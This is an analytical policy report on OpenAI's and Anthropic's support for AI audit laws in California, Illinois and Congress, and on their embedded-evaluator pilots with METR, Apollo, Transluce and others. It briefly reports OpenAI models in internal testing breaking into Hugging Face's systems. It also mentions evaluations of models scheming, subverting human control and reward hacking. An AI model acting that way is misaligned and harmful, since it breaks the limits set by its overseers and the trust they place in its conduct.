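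OpenAI and Anthropic had split over a Massachusetts proposal for regular outside assessments of models. In his post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts". That wording commits OpenAI to supporting the audits but leaves open its view of the rest of the legislation. It is consistent with Lehane's position in July that states may require audits of a company's safety practices, while the federal government takes charge of testing the models.

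SB 813 is close to that line. It directs a state agency to decide who is competent to assess AI risks, but the agency does not assess models itself and cannot order companies to admit assessors. OpenAI could therefore endorse the bill without accepting that California should run technical reviews.

Lehane gave no separate reason for endorsing AB 1405. He described it in one sentence, as creating "registration, independence, transparency, and accountability requirements for AI auditors". His only arguments for it were the general ones he made for all four bills, which were that they addressed complementary parts of AI safety, could protect people now, and could show Congress what workable safeguards looked like.

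OpenAI had a practical reason to care about AB 1405 that Lehane did not mention. SB 1119, one of the other bills he endorsed that day, would require OpenAI to hire auditors in California, and AB 1405 sets the rules for those auditors.

### Whether OpenAI had opposed the bills

No public record shows OpenAI opposing either auditor bill. It was not listed as a supporter or opponent when the Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 813 on July 1, or in the Senate's August 25 analysis of AB 1405. The registered opponents of AB 1405 were all trade associations.

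Lehane's wording is more consistent with OpenAI having stayed silent on the bills than with it having opposed them. He wrote that there were bills OpenAI "did not endorse in the past", but did not identify them. SB 1119 had been through long negotiations, and OpenAI already supported it by late August. The word "reconsidering", however, suggests that the company had looked at one or more of the bills earlier and decided not to endorse them.

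Official lists record only the positions that organizations choose to register. A company can ask for changes in private meetings or leave public opposition to a trade association. Committee staff did not list OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53 either, but Calvin accused it of working to weaken that bill. The coverage of OpenAI's endorsement contains no similar accusation about SB 813 or AB 1405. On the available evidence, OpenAI moved from public silence to support, a smaller change than its move from opposing SB 1047 to supporting the Illinois mandate.

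### SB 1119: an audit mandate that binds OpenAI

SB 1119 regulates companion chatbots that children use. State senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks wrote the bill, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT coached him.

From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. If the company allows users under 18, it must also have a procedure for users in crisis and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romance or discouraging children from seeking help. By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

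Forlini reported that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's authors on the text, and that people familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation". OpenAI said its role was to explain how the latest models work and how chatbots differ from social media. It also said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

On August 28, three days before the final votes, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. It listed the provisions it favored, including that companies "undergo independent audits". OpenAI also defended chatbots' ability to remember earlier conversations, which it considered necessary for safety and learning. The law turns this memory off by default for younger children but lets companies provide it to 16- and 17-year-olds if the companies add effective safeguards.

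Unlike SB 813 and AB 1405, SB 1119 requires companies to be audited. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and another is due every two years. A company must also be audited before releasing a substantial change that its own risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

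These are compliance audits. The auditor gets all the documents reasonably necessary, although the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has followed the law and, if not, where and why. The company sends a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days and publishes a shorter one within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. In Illinois, though, the public can read a redacted copy of the full report.

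A public prosecutor can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per child for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $50 million. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first failure to hire an auditor is $1 million.

The audit duty applies to OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT to users from the age of 13, but not to Anthropic as long as Anthropic bars users under 18. A company that bars children must still determine its users' ages or give all users the main protections meant for children, and it must publish a description of how it does this. Forlini's statement that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of having to abide by the bill is therefore slightly overstated. Of the two companies, only OpenAI endorsed a California bill in 2026 that required it to hire an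 auditor.

### A gap in the rules for the first child-safety audits

The legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section. One, which would apply only if AB 1405 failed, required auditors to be competent, free of financial ties to the company and paid regardless of the result. It also required the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. Because AB 1405 became law, the other version applies, and it leaves these matters to AB 1405.

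AB 1405's duties fall on registered auditors, but nobody has to register until January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first child-safety audits. If OpenAI hired a firm in the autumn of 2028 and received its report in December, AB 1405's detailed conflict-of-interest rules would apparently not cover the audit unless the state had opened the register early and the firm had joined it. SB 1119's backup rules would not cover it either. The only independence requirement left would be in SB 1119's definition of a child-safety audit, which requires an "independent third-party auditor" without defining "independent."

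The Government Operations Agency could close this gap by opening the register months before the deadline and encouraging auditors to join. Companies could also choose to follow AB 1405's rules from the start. But the first audits under California's only audit mandate may well follow weaker rules than legislators intended.

### AB 1864: screening orders for DNA

The fourth bill that OpenAI endorsed concerns gene synthesis, not auditors. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and some manufacturers sell benchtop machines that let laboratories make it themselves. Lehane called the bill "an important physical safeguard" because someone who designed a dangerous virus with an AI model's help would still need the physical DNA.

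AB 1864 bars these companies from producing or selling in California unless they follow a federal screening framework from September 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). In a committee analysis reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1864*, the bill's author described the screening as checking orders for dangerous pathogen sequences and confirming that customers are legitimate. Violations carry a penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

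Companies show that they comply by posting a public statement saying so, which no outsider has to check. OpenAI takes on no duties under the law. In backing the bill, OpenAI sided with one of its most persistent critics in Sacramento, Calvin's organization Encode, which was one of the bill's two sponsors.

### What the endorsement could still influence

All four bills had passed the legislature by September 9, and OpenAI's post could influence only Newsom.

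| Bill | Last floor action | OpenAI's public support | Became law | Requires an outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | August 30 | September 9 | September 9 | No |
| AB 1405 | August 30 | September 9 | September 9 | No |
| SB 1119 | August 31 | August 28 | September 10 | Yes |
| AB 1864 | August 20 | September 9 | September 30 | No |

Newsom's approval was not assured, since he had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a bill on children's chatbots in 2025. Lehane had told Politico in May that governors were "incredibly important" because they so often made the final decision, and had credited OpenAI's success in California and New York partly to its work with their governors. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had special influence over his decisions.

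OpenAI endorsed the two auditor bills very late. SB 813 reached Newsom at 4 p.m. on September 8, according to GovBuddy, and he signed it the next day. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the signing to Tuesday, September 8, but the official record gives Wednesday, the day of Lehane's post. OpenAI may have told the governor's office of its support earlier, though no letter on SB 813 or AB 1405 like the one on SB 1119 appears to be public. Without one, there is little reason to think that OpenAI affected whether either bill became law. If it had publicly supported SB 813 in July, when the trade associations were attacking the bill's commission, legislators would at least have known that a leading developer disagreed with the associations.

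## September 15, 2026: OpenAI backs audits required by federal law

Six days after Newsom signed the California bills, CBS News reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives. Chris Lehane had announced the support at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. The part he backed would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits, which neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 does. OpenAI could support either the federal bill or the California laws without committing to support the other.

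CBS News described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal audit mandate. Lehane had asked for a federal requirement in general terms on September 9, but on September 15 he supported a mandate in an actual bill, with thresholds, deadlines and fines that would apply to OpenAI.

OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, which also left it free to oppose the rest. Besides requiring audits, the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a dangerous model and would stop states from passing some AI laws.

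### The two audits in the bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two audit mandates. Both apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. The rest depends on a company's size over the previous three years:

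- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It needs the yearly compliance audit and must also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

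OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly both count as very large. A rival that had spent $12 billion but earned $3 billion would need only the compliance audit, even if its models were just as dangerous. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

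The compliance audit is nearly identical to the one in Illinois. It has the same rules on auditors' independence and access, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

The federal government would probably see more of the report than Illinois will. A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department, while Illinois officials will ordinarily get only the redacted report. However, another clause gives federal officials access to a redacted copy on request, so the drafters may have to reconcile the two clauses.

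### What a federal IVO would do

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would recommend corrections, and how it would keep up with changes in technology. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. The first draft of SB 813, in March 2025, would also have required private bodies to submit an audit plan for official approval. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the federal bill as "the most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification.

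Under the bill, the IVO would assess how a company manages risk, which is slightly different from CBS News's report that companies would submit their language models to audits. The IVO would probably have to test the models to do this well, but the bill leaves the methods to the IVO's plan and to regulations.

The IVO would have to decide whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

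Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the IVO multiplied the two numbers, it would get an expected loss of $100 million and pass the model if its benefits were worth $1 billion. An IVO that gave extra weight to disasters on that scale might fail the same model. The Under Secretary could standardize the method, but experts in biological weapons or cyberattacks would still have to judge a model's benefits to science and business, which are outside their expertise.

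Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted materials and access to records, staff and systems. Any security rules they imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so they would have less freedom to restrict an IVO than a compliance auditor. The IVO would have to report any material limit on its access. Its assessment would also cover models a developer used only internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still in internal testing.

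The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. If it delivered a report on March 1, the Under Secretary and the developer would receive it at the same time, and the following deadlines would apply:

- by March 15, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrections
- within a week of that, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate
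- by March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. They and federal officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. If new information undermined a favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report.

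### What happens after a bad finding

The bill does not expressly require a developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends, but a developer that ignored them would have to explain why to the IVO and publish a redacted version of the critical report.

If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral from an IVO. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

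Each violation of the audit rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that hired its IVO 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue for the federal penalties, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in.

IVOs would have a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But people injured in a catastrophe, or their families, could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct, not carelessness, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

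California uses the same name for a much weaker arrangement:

| | Federal IVO (proposed) | California IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for very large developers | Voluntary |
| Who designates it | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by license | The Government Operations Agency |
| What it audits | Whether the developer's framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The risks of an AI system, as agreed with the client |
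| After a bad finding | The developer must respond and publish a redacted report, and the Secretary can suspend the model if the danger is imminent | SB 813 requires no action, and the client may keep the report private |

### How the bill changed after June

The audit mandates began in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft also covered education, jobs and research. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the FRONTIER Act from this draft and introduced it as a separate bill.

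Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire an IVO twice a year. A single audit would have checked both whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The July bill split this into two audits and limited the more demanding one to the biggest companies. A developer earning $600 million a year would have needed an IVO under the draft but would now need at most a yearly compliance audit.

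Both the draft and the July bill call for sending audit reports to the government, but only the July bill requires that they be published. The power to suspend a model also appears to be new, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft does not include it.

The draft gave developers a year from enactment to hire an IVO, even if no licensed IVO existed by then. Under the July bill, the year starts when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. This is fairer to developers, but an administration that disliked the audits could delay them indefinitely by licensing nobody. The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment but has no deadline for granting a license.

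Even without deliberate delay, the IVO assessments could start late. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, and the first license had followed a year later, very large developers would have had until January 2029 to hire an IVO. The compliance audits do not depend on licenses, and large developers would have had to hire an auditor by January 2028, when the Illinois mandate also begins.

### What would happen to state audit laws

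Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have overridden any state law specifically targeting the development of AI models, but only for three years. The audit mandate would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed it.

The July bill's preemption is narrower, but it has no expiry date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification related to those risks, and incident reporting. They could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set rules for their own AI purchases.

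The bill's effect on Illinois depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If "new" means obligations that states create after Congress acts, Illinois could keep the audit mandate in SB 315. If it means any obligation beyond those in federal law, Illinois could lose the mandate, and California could lose most of SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Peters favored uniform standards over fifty different state regimes, which fits the second reading better. A court would probably have to decide which reading is correct.

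The practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic might be small in Illinois. SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with a federal law that has comparable audits and incident reporting, and the federal audit is almost identical to the one SB 315 requires. Even if Illinois lost its audit mandate, its attorney general could opt in to enforce the federal one.

The federal bill would restrict Massachusetts more. If it became law before the state's legislature passed the proposal for outside assessments every four months, those assessments would be a new obligation on either reading, and the state could not enforce them.

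SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive, because the federal clause covers obligations on developers, and these laws put duties on auditors and a state agency. But they would matter less for frontier AI. An IVO designated by California would need a federal license to do the compulsory assessments. An auditor checking compliance with federal law would not have to join California's register, which covers audits of compliance with state law. AB 1405 would still matter for the child-safety audits under SB 1119, since the federal bill leaves child protection to the states.

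OpenAI's position on the preemption clause is unclear. In March 2025, it asked the federal government to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). By September 2026, it supported relying on state laws until Congress passed national rules. Both positions suggest OpenAI would welcome a federal law that replaced the state requirements. But Lehane's support for the audits is not evidence that he supported this clause, and the bill could require the audits without it.

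### Objections to the bill

The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because it thought the preemption would block even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. It changed its mind after the sponsors limited the preemption to catastrophic risks. In a release from her office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, Rep. Lori Trahan credited the group's criticism with improving the bill. The release does not mention that the sponsors had also removed the three-year limit. Without that limit, states would have to wait for Congress to change the federal rules if they turn out to be weak.

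*Congress needs an AI framework now*, a 2026 opinion article in Fortune, argued that the fight over state powers should not hold up federal oversight and that a bill did not have to settle the whole question at once. Congress could follow this advice by passing the audit requirement without the preemption. But the bill might then lose support, because a single set of rules is one of the main things it offers companies.

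Others thought the June draft was too weak. A safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' commission on AI also found it inadequate. The power to suspend models addresses part of this criticism, but fewer companies would now need an IVO.

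In August, Germer (2026) also criticized the July bill in the accounting press. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* called the bill "a meaningful step forward" but argued that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and by letting IVOs demand a company's records. But its audit provisions don't require a company to record its reasons when it makes a safety decision, so an IVO arriving months later might find little to examine.

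The bill is stricter about independence than the California laws because an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry before getting a license. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent enough. But developers would still choose their IVOs, so the problem of repeat business would remain unless the Under Secretary's rules on funding and conflicts of interest dealt with it.

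### Where Anthropic stands

Anthropic's position on H.R. 9925 is also unclear. In June, it published a framework describing what it wanted a federal law to contain, but that was six weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill.

The bill contains much of it, including regular outside assessments, access to unredacted documents and coverage of models used only inside the company. It also gives the government more power over models than some of Anthropic's options did, because the Secretary of Commerce could act on their own finding.

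Another clause in the bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The model's developer could ask for a hearing after a provisional order, and a final order would need written reasons. Anthropic also had reason to care about this clause because the Commerce Department had restricted two of its models in June under export controls, which have no such procedure. The clause would not necessarily have prevented that, because it does not cover restrictions imposed for other reasons, such as concern about foreign access.

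In other ways the bill is weaker than the framework. Its computing-power threshold for covering a model is ten times the one Anthropic proposed, and the developer, not the evaluator, publishes the assessment and chooses what to redact. Anthropic opposed letting a federal law override state laws if the federal law was weaker than the strongest measures in the framework, so Anthropic could reasonably support the bill's audits and still oppose its preemption of state laws.

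### The bill after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. In early September, LegiScan listed no action on it after July 23, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The article's photo shows Lehane on a panel with Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, so OpenAI was in contact with him.

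Many observers had expected the June draft to fail because members of Congress and parts of the industry opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The narrower July bill had better prospects but little time. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

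Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January. Trahan's party will then decide which bills get hearings and votes, and that could help a new version of the bill. But House Democrats' AI commission found the June draft too weak, so House Democrats may want stricter audits or less preemption. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

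## October to December 2026: the companies' later conduct and the explanations of their support

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, both companies let outside evaluators into their offices, though no law required it. Dario Amodei pledged this for Anthropic in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405 three days earlier. A company that admits outsiders gives up some control over its secrets and its reputation. The terms each company agreed to are therefore better evidence of its attitude to audits than its endorsement of two laws that don't require them.

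Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models still in training, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). This role combines a compliance audit with a technical assessment. The September pledge went further than Anthropic's June proposal, which would have had developers certify their own compliance.

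### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first such team on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It consists of six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can, however, require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

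METR is funded by donations. It took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment there, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff started the assessment on August 12, a month before Amodei's pledge and the same month Anthropic endorsed the California bills. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

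METR published its findings on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, which was sensitive because Amodei had listed automated AI research among the four risks he wanted the law to cover.

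METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much of the basis for its conclusion they cannot check.

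These terms gave Anthropic more control than its own June framework would have allowed. A right to redact anything non-public, even if a company rarely uses it, is much broader than the framework's protection for a few kinds of confidential detail.

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it was too small, was not independent enough and had only the authority Anthropic chose to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thought the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss them. SB 813 would not change this, because it gives auditors no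 right of access.

Anthropic has also hired on a larger scale. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

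### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI used to keep tighter control over what outside testers published. Under the rules it described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it reviewed and approved their publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. It offered all testers compensation that did not depend on their results, though some declined it.

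On September 22, 2026, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors. One was that a company should get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Then on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their assignments are narrow:

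- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task.
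- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce set out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

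The agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found such a model behaving like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, but Apollo had no logs and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

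Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

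Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought the program plausibly met that looser commitment. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

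### Whether these evaluators would qualify under SB 813

None of these organizations can be a California IVO yet, because the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set its criteria. But a rough comparison is already possible from the law's text.

METR and Transluce meet SB 813's requirement that an assessor's fee not depend on the result, because neither takes a fee for this work. They also decide what their reports conclude. Redactions can weaken a report, but they do not let the company rewrite it.

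The definition of an IVO is harder to apply because it excludes an auditor with "operational" or "management" dependence on the company it assesses. Embedded evaluators work in the company's offices, on its equipment, with whatever access it grants, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff. A strict reading would disqualify them and favor outsiders who test models remotely and learn less. A more sensible test is probably whether the organization could continue without the company, as METR could if it lost its desks at Anthropic, because donors fund it. The agency will need to say which reading it intends.

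Accenture and Goodfire raise more conventional conflicts of interest. Accenture has a joint investment program with the company it evaluates. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. SB 813 does not automatically rule out either relationship and leaves the agency to judge them.

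Anthropic's own standard is stricter than SB 813 on financial dependence, which the law's definition no longer mentions. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

### The low cost of the California laws

The simplest explanation of the endorsements is that they committed the companies to almost nothing. Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, and Gizmodo hinted at this in a headline that called the bills "AI Industry-Approved". The explanation fits OpenAI's timing well, since the company endorsed the bills only after SB 813 had lost its commission and both bills had passed.

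But the fact that the bills required little of companies explains only why a company would not oppose them, not why it would support them. The trade associations opposed AB 1405 even though its rules were voluntary, probably because they expected mandates to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic could also see that risk. Both companies also supported the Illinois audit mandate, and OpenAI supported the one in SB 1119, so neither company endorsed only laws that required little of it.

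OpenAI answers the charge by saying that it wants a stronger duty than California imposed. Lehane wrote on September 9 that Congress, rather than the states, should require technical assessments. Anthropic had asked for the same duty in June and, unlike OpenAI, apparently also accepted it from a state, since the two companies disagreed about the Massachusetts proposal. The explanation that the companies backed measures that would burden them little therefore fits OpenAI better, at least for SB 813. OpenAI has backed state mandates for compliance audits but not for technical assessments, and the restrictions in its November agreements suggest that it finds the access needed for technical assessments burdensome.

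The FRONTIER Act complicates this, because a federal IVO would have much more access than OpenAI gave Apollo or Transluce. OpenAI may have supported the bill's audits because it thought the bill was unlikely to pass soon, or because it is more willing to give access when its rivals must do the same.

### A burden on competitors

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Fortune in August that stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He argued that large developers can afford safety teams, monitoring technology and review committees, while for newer companies "all of these things slow down development". He was discussing OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, not the auditor bills (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026).

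OpenAI has supplied some of the best evidence for this view. It said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its August 2025 letter to Newsom said of compliance costs that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI therefore knew that regulation could favor it over smaller rivals. It was arguing that those rivals should be spared the costs, and this argument is the closest it has come to answering Kimura.

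The laws the two companies supported mostly spare small developers. The main duties in SB 53 and the Illinois law apply only to large companies, and the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only from the very largest, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay for the stricter audit and start-ups would not. Kimura's argument depends on the rules eventually reaching more companies. SB 1119 comes closest to that, because smaller chatbot companies lose their exemption from its audits in 2032. SB 813 and AB 1405 put no burden on any developer, so the companies could not have supported those two laws to build a moat unless they were anticipating later mandates.

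The moat argument seems weaker to me than a more modest version of it, in which each company wants its large rivals to bear the costs it already bears.

Amodei asked every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. A law would end the disadvantage of going first. A desire for equal rules explains Anthropic's support better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic gave outsiders more access and has more to gain if rivals must match it. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report also show how much it worries about helping competitors. Wanting equal rules is a commercial motive, but it differs from wanting to shut newcomers out.

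### One standard in place of many

Lehane has argued openly for this explanation, and it accounts for more of OpenAI's record than any other. OpenAI wanted uniform rules throughout, though its tactics changed. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because it wanted federal rules, asked in 2025 for a way to avoid state requirements, and turned to reverse federalism in 2026.

The two auditor laws fit awkwardly with a strategy of seeking uniform rules, since no other state had passed anything like them. But they do little harm to that strategy, because they create no duties for developers that could conflict with another state's. The desire for uniformity cannot explain why OpenAI wanted the standard to include yearly audits, which California and New York had left out.

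For Anthropic the explanation is weak, since it would rather keep differing state laws than accept a weak federal law that overrides them.

Political spending suggests the same difference between the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, the committee that opposed state AI laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brockman's gifts were personal, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than Anthropic's donation is of Anthropic's. But they make it less likely that all of OpenAI's leaders had come to favor state regulation.

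### Greater risks

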